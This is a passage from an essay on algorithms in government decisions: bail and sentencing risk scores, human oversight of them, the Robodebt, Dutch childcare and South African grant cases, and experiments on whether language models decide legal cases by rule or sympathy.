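Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A points score, developed on local defendants, recommended detaining the riskiest 16%. Judges saw the score and the recommendation in a report that also contained facts not used in the score, such as the defendant's address and warnings from court staff about mental illness. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

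To compare a judge with the tool, the researchers needed to know how often people would have offended or missed court if the tool had released the same share of defendants as she did. Selective labels hide some of these outcomes, but this city, like New York, assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Of the defendants who score below a given cut-off, one judge might release 80%, another 90% and another nearly all. Among these defendants, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate of those each judge released against her release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off were released, as the tool would do. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to match each judge's own release rate.

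On average, misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and about 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The 69% figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points, but the overall misconduct rates also suggest that the judges as a group did worse than a lottery. Of the people they released, 15.9% offended or missed court. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Total misconduct would have been higher because more people would have been free, but if the estimate is right, the people jailed would on average have been slightly less likely to offend or miss court than the people released.

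The other 10%, who beat the tool on accuracy, also tended to produce smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk.

The researchers also tested whether the weaker judges were good at something else. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Against a more sophisticated algorithm, like the one from the New York simulation, the share that did worse rose to 95%.

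Stronger and weaker judges overruled the tool about equally often, and for people with similar records. They differed in how they used facts that the tool lacked. The researchers built a model of the judges' habits, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The stronger judges did better than the model and the weaker ones did worse, so the weaker judges departed from their habits mostly because of noise.

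Some of that noise reflects how the weaker judges weighed facts about defendants. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were also more willing to release people about whom court staff had given warnings, although those warnings did predict risk. They set cash bail more often, while the stronger judges were more likely to order supervision or addiction treatment. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones put more weight on race.

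A judge sometimes hears the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, usually after a different judge released him. The case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. Yet over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

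These contrasts warrant caution for two reasons. The researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. And the judges usually decided from the written report, before a video hearing that generally lasted under five minutes and in which they seldom asked questions, so they had little chance to learn personal details the report left out. The results are evidence against quick overrides based on paperwork, but weaker evidence about officials who spend an hour with the person.

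### If good judgement is scarce

A court could let only the best 10% of judges overrule the tool, but it would have trouble identifying them. Years of experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges, but that was the only clear result among eight characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

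A judge's record is a better guide. If her misconduct rate was one point worse than the tool's in the first half of her cases, it was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so skill seems to be real and lasting. But even with about 600 cases for the average judge in the study, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on. A court that rated its judges this way would have to let the bad ones keep making mistakes while it collected the data. Once it stopped a judge from overruling the tool, it could also no longer tell whether she had improved.

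If the court can't tell which judges override the algorithm well, it has to decide by average performance, and in this city the algorithm does better on average. The researchers estimate that following it at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. They also suggest teaching weaker judges to look for the facts that stronger judges notice, or adding those facts to the algorithm. Adding them would make some overrides unnecessary, but only facts that someone thought to collect can be added. For example, a new form might record addiction but would still leave out that a defendant's older brother planned the thefts.

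Research on other professions has broadly similar findings, with exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overruled a test ended up with worse staff. In another study, most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

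### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change what an official stands to lose, as well as provide a forecast with a threshold attached. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's law to separate these two effects.

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges set bail over the telephone, and court staff could tell them whether a points score rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new law then kept the same score but recommended release without cash bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override this recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Because judges could already learn the rating, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions if it mattered only as information about risk.

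The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%. Albright also compared people who scored 13 points, just inside the moderate-risk category, with people who scored 14, just inside the high-risk category. Those at 13 had always had an advantage because of the milder label, and it grew from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points after the law changed.

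The law also required judges to consider the rating, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had been using it in about 80% of cases. With the other cases accounted for, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the line by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of people just above the line avoided cash bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. A judge who releases a man on her own initiative is blamed if he commits a crime, but if she followed the state's recommendation, she can shift the blame to the legislature. Under the threshold rule, this reduces her personal share of C_FN, so she will release higher-risk people than before even though her forecasts have not changed. The same logic would make her more reluctant to release someone against a recommendation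 to detain.

The results fit this account, but Albright did not measure blame, and other motives would produce the same pattern. McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), describe a more general motive, which is that people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it. Some Kentucky judges may also have thought that elected legislators had the right to set the cost ratio. The legislators did so by choosing to stop recommending leniency at 14 points, when matching what judges were already doing would have required stopping at 4.

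### Who received leniency in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, suspect that risk scores similarly protected judges from blame in Virginia, which added the scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For sex offenders, the score could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences fell on average, possibly because judges could use a low score to justify leniency. Many judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

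The state used a risk score to recommend keeping low-risk people convicted of non-violent crimes out of jail and prison. People who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges still locked up more than half of the people with the recommendation. Total imprisonment for these crimes did not change statewide, and the researchers found no reliable fall in reoffending.

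Much of the gap between the recommendations and the sentences concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so the score counted youth heavily against them. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more past terms in prison or jail added only 9. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy because they think young people are less to blame. After the state adopted the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

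This looks like normative judgement. Judges could think that a 20-year-old deserved a shorter sentence without believing that he was safe, and sentencing law allows for that, unlike bail law in the mid-Atlantic city. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the study, describes the departures as systematic and suggestive of "alternative objectives". If judges had always followed the score, there would have been less imprisonment overall, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

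Judges who were free to depart from the algorithm's recommendations also treated Black defendants more harshly. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, after allowing for differences between judges. Young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and women about 12% shorter than men. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes similar findings by a researcher there. When the software recommended probation, judges refused it more often to Black defendants, whose jail terms were on average a month longer than those of similar white defendants. A court can't easily let officials spare the young for good reasons without also leaving them free to favour white people for bad ones.

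Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, which the 2019 version of the study takes as a sign that they did not find it useful. Many may never have known it well, since only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with their risk tool in a survey that the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* cites. But they had little to lose by ignoring it, because its AUC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. A machine learning model that the researchers built with many more facts reached only 0.59.

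### Human oversight as a safeguard

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by promising that a person will make or check the final decision. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them wrongly assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, when the evidence suggests they cannot. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when it does harm, a front-line official who could not have prevented it gets the blame.

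One worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a much-cited case, Polish job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they were offered. Staff could change a profile, but did so in less than 1% of cases. The low rate alone doesn't prove bias, because staff would also rarely change profiles that were correct. But staff were short of time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors. Albright makes the same point about blame in a different setting.

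Other evidence suggests that officials do not simply defer to machines. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. American judges frequently overrule risk tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The rise in lenient bail in Kentucky was sizeable, however.

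This does not justify the policies that Green criticises. Oversight works only if officials overrule the algorithm when it is wrong and not when it is right, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled it freely and made things worse. A 2021 review by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help did best in only 16 of them.

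The most encouraging evidence comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about child abuse see a risk score, and for a time a software fault gave some families the wrong one. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Overseers are there to catch such errors, and these staff could check the score against much of the family history used to calculate it. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that racial and economic disparities were much smaller in the decisions staff made with the tool than they would have been under the tool alone, though this doesn't show that staff were right about particular children.

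Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Colorado, where teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams saw a risk score for only some of the children. Hospital admissions for injury were roughly 30% lower among those children, and notes of the teams' discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate more on other features of the report. The trial is good evidence that a score can help people make these decisions, but weaker evidence that people improve on the score, because it had no group of children whose cases were decided by the score alone.

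Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. Courts that assign cases at random and record who comes back could produce that evidence with the method used in the mid-Atlantic city. A benefits office would find this harder, because it often sends its hardest claims to its most experienced staff and has no record of its mistake when it wrongly refuses someone who never appeals.

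## What happens to discretion when a decision is automated?

Unlike a judge who overrules a risk score, officials in many tax and benefits offices never see the cases being decided. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that software made 77% of the decisions on Dutch child benefit in 2014 and settles about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch people submit each year. These offices still have discretion, but most of it has moved to people who never meet a claimant and who write the rules, choose the data and set the thresholds.

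### From the counter to the code

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other front-line officials make policy in practice. They have more work than time, and their rules leave room for choice. A welfare worker who cannot investigate every claim might believe most claimants and demand documents from a few. Her way of choosing those few is in effect a policy, although the legislature never voted on it. Chang and Brewer (2022) note that Lipsky at first explained this discretion as a way of coping with the dilemmas of the job. If he was right, replacing the official with software does not remove the need for discretion, because an agency that can't check everyone still has to decide whom to check.

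Dutch officials once had a great deal of discretion. Until the end of the 1980s they had few detailed rules and no independent administrative court to answer to, and office custom filled the gaps. Women students, for example, received smaller grants because officials assumed women could sew their own clothes. At first, computers only typed out the officials' decisions. Later they supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, and then calculated the decision itself from a form officials filled in. Officials could still change a result they disliked by changing what they entered, until claimants began filling in the forms themselves online. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, called the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which system analysts and software designers have the most influence over decisions.

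A rule may limit a benefit to people with "insufficient means". An official at a counter decides whether a loan from a claimant's sister counts against the claimant. When the decision is automated, a programmer has to settle that question for everyone in advance, even if only by leaving no box for loans on the form. Somebody must also choose whether to measure income by the week or by the year, which database to trust, and what happens when two databases disagree. Each of these choices, however technical, helps determine who gets the money.

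The settings of an app can have the same effect. American states must electronically verify the hours of carers they pay to look after disabled people at home. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, describe how Arkansas chose an app with optional location tracking. Carers triggered a breach if they left the property to run an errand or to go out with the person they looked after. Federal law let states leave out the optional features and exempt some carers, as Virginia did but Arkansas did not. Front-line officials in Arkansas did not make that choice and could not undo it for a particular family.

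The people who make such choices may not work for the agency that acts on them. When the Dutch tax office calculates someone's income, the figure goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide who qualifies for means-tested help. Zouridis and colleagues found that mistakes are hard to remove. In some systems, staff cannot delete a wrong entry and can only add a note to it. People had also added to the programs they studied over so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the code. An official's unfair prejudice about women students was easier to question, because a colleague could ask her about it.

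Researchers disagree about how complete the move has been. Zouridis and colleagues themselves point out that ministers and senior managers still have to approve new software, so formal authority has stayed where it was. They also cite a 2007 study by Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff kept some freedom of interpretation and that computers mainly hid it from managers. In Ontario, welfare caseworkers found ways around software that the government had introduced to make them less generous. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* raises a different objection, that discretion is not exercised in the algorithm itself, which can only restrict the discretion that legislators expected officials to use. This dispute is partly about words, since both accounts attribute the choices to the people around the software, but it matters in court. In many countries,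 an official who is legally required to use her own judgement acts unlawfully if she simply adopts the computer's output.

The Dutch benefit programs only did arithmetic with the data they received. With machine learning, nobody writes down the rule that leads from the facts to the decision. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) use the term *artificial discretion* for AI that supports or replaces an official's discretion. They expect it to be cheaper than human discretion, easier to extend to millions of cases, and often more consistent, because software doesn't get tired or take bribes. They also note that it gives elected politicians more control, since fewer officials stand between them and the public. Their main worries are inequality, weaker accountability, and the temptation to build overly ambitious systems because adding another million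 cases costs so little. They recommend full automation mostly for tasks that need little discretion.

With artificial discretion, the choices that matter are which past cases the developers use, which outcome they tell the system to predict, and what the agency does with the prediction. A Flemish tool predicts which jobseekers will stay unemployed for a long time, and one study found that it was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly label people as high-risk if they were born abroad. A wrongly labelled jobseeker may benefit if the label leads to an offer of free training, but is punished if it leads to a compulsory work programme or the loss of benefits. Managers decide what the label leads to after the data analysts have finished, and the model's accuracy figures don't reflect that decision.

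Using more AI does not always reduce officials' discretion. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared the use of AI in health insurance auditing and in policing, and found that its effect on discretion did not rise or fall steadily with how automated the organisation already was. But they think AI may push even organisations that resisted earlier computer systems towards the system-level form.

### The indifferent bureaucrat

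A front-line official also has an attitude towards the people she deals with. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka holds that policy works only if such officials can act as "sensible moral agents", and describes how the pressures of the job wear down this capacity. Some officials become indifferent and only process files. Others become enforcers who suspect everyone of cheating, or carers who bend the rules for the person in front of them.

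Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, applies this way of thinking to software. She argues that a government's AI often has more in common with a front-line official than with a neutral fact-finding instrument or something like a policymaker, which is how most ethical discussion treats it. Like the official, it applies a policy to one person after another. She thinks its treatment of people often resembles that of the indifferent official. An agency that replaces hundreds of officials with one such system ends up with the same disposition in every case.

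The comparison is an analogy, since a program has no sympathy to withhold. It describes decisions that depend only on the program's inputs, even when a decent official would have cared about something else. Uniformity makes this worse because officials with different attitudes can correct each other. The enforcer catches fraudulent claims that the carer would approve, and the carer defends a widow's claim when the enforcer wants to refuse it. Vredenburgh argued in an earlier article, *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* (2022), that officials should have more room to act on their own purposes than some political philosophers allow.

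But a claimant can't choose her official, and if she meets the enforcer, she might well prefer a machine with the impersonality that Weber valued. Zouridis and colleagues accept that automation has made it harder to respond to unusual cases, but they also say it has made the large agencies faster, and fairer because individual officials' prejudices no longer affect who gets a benefit. Moral dispositions also varied among the Virginia judges, who gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score.

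If ten officials handle 1,000 claims each, and each official has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a new rule, then on average 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants suffer. A single program with the same chance of containing the mistake also harms 1,000 people on average, but it harms either nobody or all 10,000. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of errors should be indifferent between the officials and the program.

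Automation changes how the agency discovers errors. When one official refuses claims that nine others would grant, a supervisor can notice the contrast. The studies of bail judges relied on the same kind of contrast, between strict judges and lenient ones. A uniform system allows no such comparison unless the agency deliberately treats similar cases differently. But once somebody finds the error, correcting one program fixes all 10,000 cases, and a single lawsuit can stop the program. Vredenburgh's argument is therefore most persuasive when a rule is new or disputed and may well be wrong, and weaker when the law is clear and officials differ mainly in their prejudices.

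### Robodebt

A uniform error can do a lot of damage, as it did in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Computers compared the yearly income in tax records with the income people had declared each fortnight while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatches themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the government spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits above what they would have been due on that average income.

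Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in a year by working in 13 of its 26 fortnights, at A$2,000 each. She claimed benefits only in the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and correctly declared that she had earned nothing in those fortnights. Averaging spreads her income evenly, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Suppose also that, under simplified rules, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

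| In each fortnight without work | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850, although she received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but not for people with irregular work, who are among those most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

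A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not permit debts based on averaging. The proposal that reached the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention that the law needed to change, and Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

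Bednarz and Zalnieriute put the cost of the affair at A$1.8 billion, and quote the judge who approved a class action settlement as calling it "a massive failure of public administration". Individual appeals did little to stop it. The outside tribunal that hears benefit appeals corrected only 0.05% of the debts. Some of its members held as early as 2017 that averaging was unlawful, but the department accepted those decisions and kept pursuing the other cases. Because it did not appeal, no higher court had to rule on the method.

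An official who saw six months without work in the woman's file would probably have spotted the problem, so contextual judgement would have prevented many of these debts. *Automated States* contrasts Robodebt with student aid in Sweden, where caseworkers explained the discrepancy and let people correct it at once. But staff had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, so putting a human in charge did not guarantee a correct debt. A program that required evidence for each fortnight before raising a debt would have protected people just as well, and the law already required such evidence. Some people did exercise judgement during Robodebt. The lawyers, the tribunal members and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned senior managers in 2017, all saw the problem but had no power to stop it.

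### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, under a separate scheme from the child benefit mentioned earlier, and settles the exact amount later. For more than a decade, the tax office treated small faults in a claim as grounds for reclaiming the whole advance. Suppose a year's childcare cost €13,000, of which the state paid €12,000 and the parent owed €1,000. If the parent could prove paying only €900, the office could demand the whole €12,000 back. It did this to tens of thousands of parents, many of whom lost their savings, their homes or their marriages.

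Officials said they had no choice under the law, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed. In October 2019, the Council reversed its position and held that the law had allowed officials to reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had not amended the law in the meantime. Officials had always had the discretion that could have spared these families, but they and the court had decided that it did not exist.

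From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past claims to pick out applications with a high risk of errors. As Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the applications the model scored as riskiest, without knowing why the scores were high. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax office.

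But officials used the model only to choose whom to examine, and they did much of the damage themselves. Fraud teams stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. Officials labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, wrote in 2017 that the office had acted unlawfully in one such group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month.

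The case complicates Vredenburgh's argument. She fears that software will make decisions uniformly harsh, but in this agency political pressure to catch fraudsters had made the officials uniformly harsh. An official who could see that a mother was €100 short and felt free to act on it would have prevented her ruin. A rule that reclaimed only the amount she could not account for would also have prevented it, even if an enforcer had handled her case.

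### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with incomes of R624 a month or less. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, compares applicants' details with government databases and has their banks report deposits into their accounts.

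If an unemployed man's brother sends him R700 to buy school shoes for a niece, the bank check registers R700 of income, and he loses that month's grant. The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged this and other rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025. The judge held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money to which the person has a legal right. He declared the bank and database checks unconstitutional and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices too. He also struck down a rule that barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, which the government had conceded was too narrow. He ordered the government to produce a plan for raising the grant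 and the income limit, both of which had lost value to inflation.

The regulations did not properly explain what to do when the bank and a database disagreed, and Twala criticised them for leaving officials with "unfettered discretion" over a constitutional right, so he did not simply want officials to have more freedom. He found fault with the definition of income and the evidence the agency accepted, and a government could fix both without asking anyone to judge individual cases. An official at a counter could have asked the man about the R700, but a program that ignored one-off deposits would also have got his case right. An appeal that let applicants explain would have caught many of the remaining mistakes.

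At the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the state argued that officials could not process applications on this scale. Damons (2026), in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that its lawyer put the number of people on the system at about 15 million and predicted "administrative paralysis" if officials had to handle the applications. He admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the applicants replied that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. An appeal that considers no new evidence mostly repeats the original check, so we can infer little from a high failure rate about whether the first decisions were right.

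The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and reserved their decision. The ruling was still pending on 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government had put off a permanent replacement for the grant until the court rules.

The dispute over the software was also about money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified, but it budgeted for only 10.5 million. After stricter rules took effect in April 2022, the number of approved applicants fell within a month from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The online form and the bank check did not cause the whole drop, because the new rules also temporarily lowered the income limit. Twala concluded that the government had used the checks to hold down the number of recipients. The National Treasury denied this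 and said the checks were meant to prevent fraud and waste. According to Damons, it also warned that wider access and higher payments could cost up to R139 billion a year.

A government that cannot pay everyone has to ration, and deciding who should go without requires normative judgement. The government in this case could have lowered the income limit openly and defended the decision in parliament. If Twala is right, it instead rationed through an old database and a bank check, which excluded people more or less regardless of how hungry they were.

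### Crude rules and optimisation

The rules that did most of the harm in these cases were fixed rules that a clerk could have applied by hand. Averaging a year's income, reclaiming a whole subsidy and counting every deposit do not involve estimating a probability or weighing the harm of one error against another. These rules did not use decision-theoretic optimisation, so their failure is weak evidence against it. Critics of automated government nonetheless often cite such cases as warnings about AI. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an opinion piece by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, draws that lesson from the South African ruling, though Gaffley accepts that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves.

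A calculation of expected costs would have counted against at least two of the rules. Suppose that checking the payslips behind an averaged debt costs A$100 and reveals whether the debt is real. The department should check whenever the chance that the debt is false, multiplied by the harm of pursuing a false debt, is more than A$100. With a 30% chance of error and harm worth A$2,000, the expected harm is A$600, six times the cost of checking.

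In South Africa, the applicants cited a 2021 report estimating that the agency had rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants because of outdated employment data. Those 4.5 million may have been almost everyone it rejected. If so, a match in the database was hardly any evidence that someone was ineligible, and refusing people because of it would make sense only if the government thought a wrong payment was far worse than a wrong refusal.

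The Dutch risk model is more relevant evidence, because it did make statistical predictions. Its developers built it to find claims with errors, and its score left out the harm an investigation would do to an innocent family. Better predictions would not have added that harm to the score. The Robodebt formula has the same gap. If a department counts only its own revenue, it will set *H* close to zero, and checking a payslip will never appear worthwhile under the formula. The politicians who approved Robodebt wanted savings of more than A$1 billion, and there is little reason to think they would have given an optimising system a kinder objective.

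## Can language models weigh a rule against the facts of a case?

The bank check in South Africa would have counted the brother's R700 as income whatever explanation the unemployed man gave. A language model can read his explanation alongside the regulation and draft a decision for or against him. It is less clear how much weight a model gives such an explanation when the rule supports the opposite decision.

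People already use language models in legal decisions. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their work. It also describes an AI-led arbitration service that the American Arbitration Association launched in 2026, in which a person reviews the AI's output.

Most of the experiments measure how far a model's decisions show *formalism*, or deciding by the legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or fairness. Legal realists argue that judges have never decided cases this way. They say judges also depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law is often better for it.

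### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal modelled on a real case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes because he supported the troops who committed them. He argued that the prosecution should have had to prove he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

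The researchers gave half the judges an earlier ruling by the tribunal that required this proof, and the other half one that did not. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission or a man who had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The earlier ruling was legally relevant, though not binding, and the researchers treated the defendant's character as irrelevant.

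The earlier ruling had no clear effect on the judges, but they were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man. Law students who later did the same exercise followed the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character hardly affected them.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. It decided much as the students had. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the earlier ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful. In that version, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did.

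Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It still treated the two defendants alike, and it stopped following the earlier ruling. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it wrote about the wider social consequences but still upheld the conviction. When they asked it how 25 judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it was given.

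Posner and Saran found that the defendant's character made a difference only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. They present this as bringing the model closer to the judges, but by their own description the effect was opposite to the judges', since GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was remorseful.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, February 2025) argued that human judging involves something AI "by its nature" cannot replicate. The published version of the study, a year later, includes models that show some of the judges' behaviour. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic defendant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within 7 percentage points of the judges' rates on average at one randomness setting. But at another setting it tended to do the opposite of what the earlier ruling supported,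 so its resemblance to the judges may owe more to confusion than to any feel for justice. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, followed the earlier ruling and ignored sympathy.

GPT-4o could not take in the whole file, so Posner and Saran gave it summaries of the longest documents. They suggest that it may have missed the defendant's character because the summaries lost subtle cues. But they also report that the details about the defendant were only in the agreed facts and the two sides' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

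### A car accident and a cap on damages

In 2024 Daniel Klerman and Spamann published an experiment in which they gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case than a war-crimes appeal. A woman is badly hurt when her friend crashes the car he is driving. The court has valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas at the time capped such damages at $250,000, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people live in the other.

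Some judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, where a *rule* required them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where they had to decide under a looser *standard* which state was most closely connected with the case, and apply that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which person deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

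In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on all eight versions of the case, 25 times each. In all 200 runs, it reached the result that counted as legally correct in the experiment, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges clearly favoured the more sympathetic party.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
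| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived. This was correct in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so its consistent approach produced a score that looks like guessing.

The judges' 52% mostly reflects the South Dakota version, which had 48 of the 61 judges. By the paper's counts, 22 of those 48 followed the law (46%), compared with 10 of the 13 in the Wyoming version (77%). Most of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges therefore comes from South Dakota's standard, where it is harder to say what the law requires.

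### Wisdom or error?

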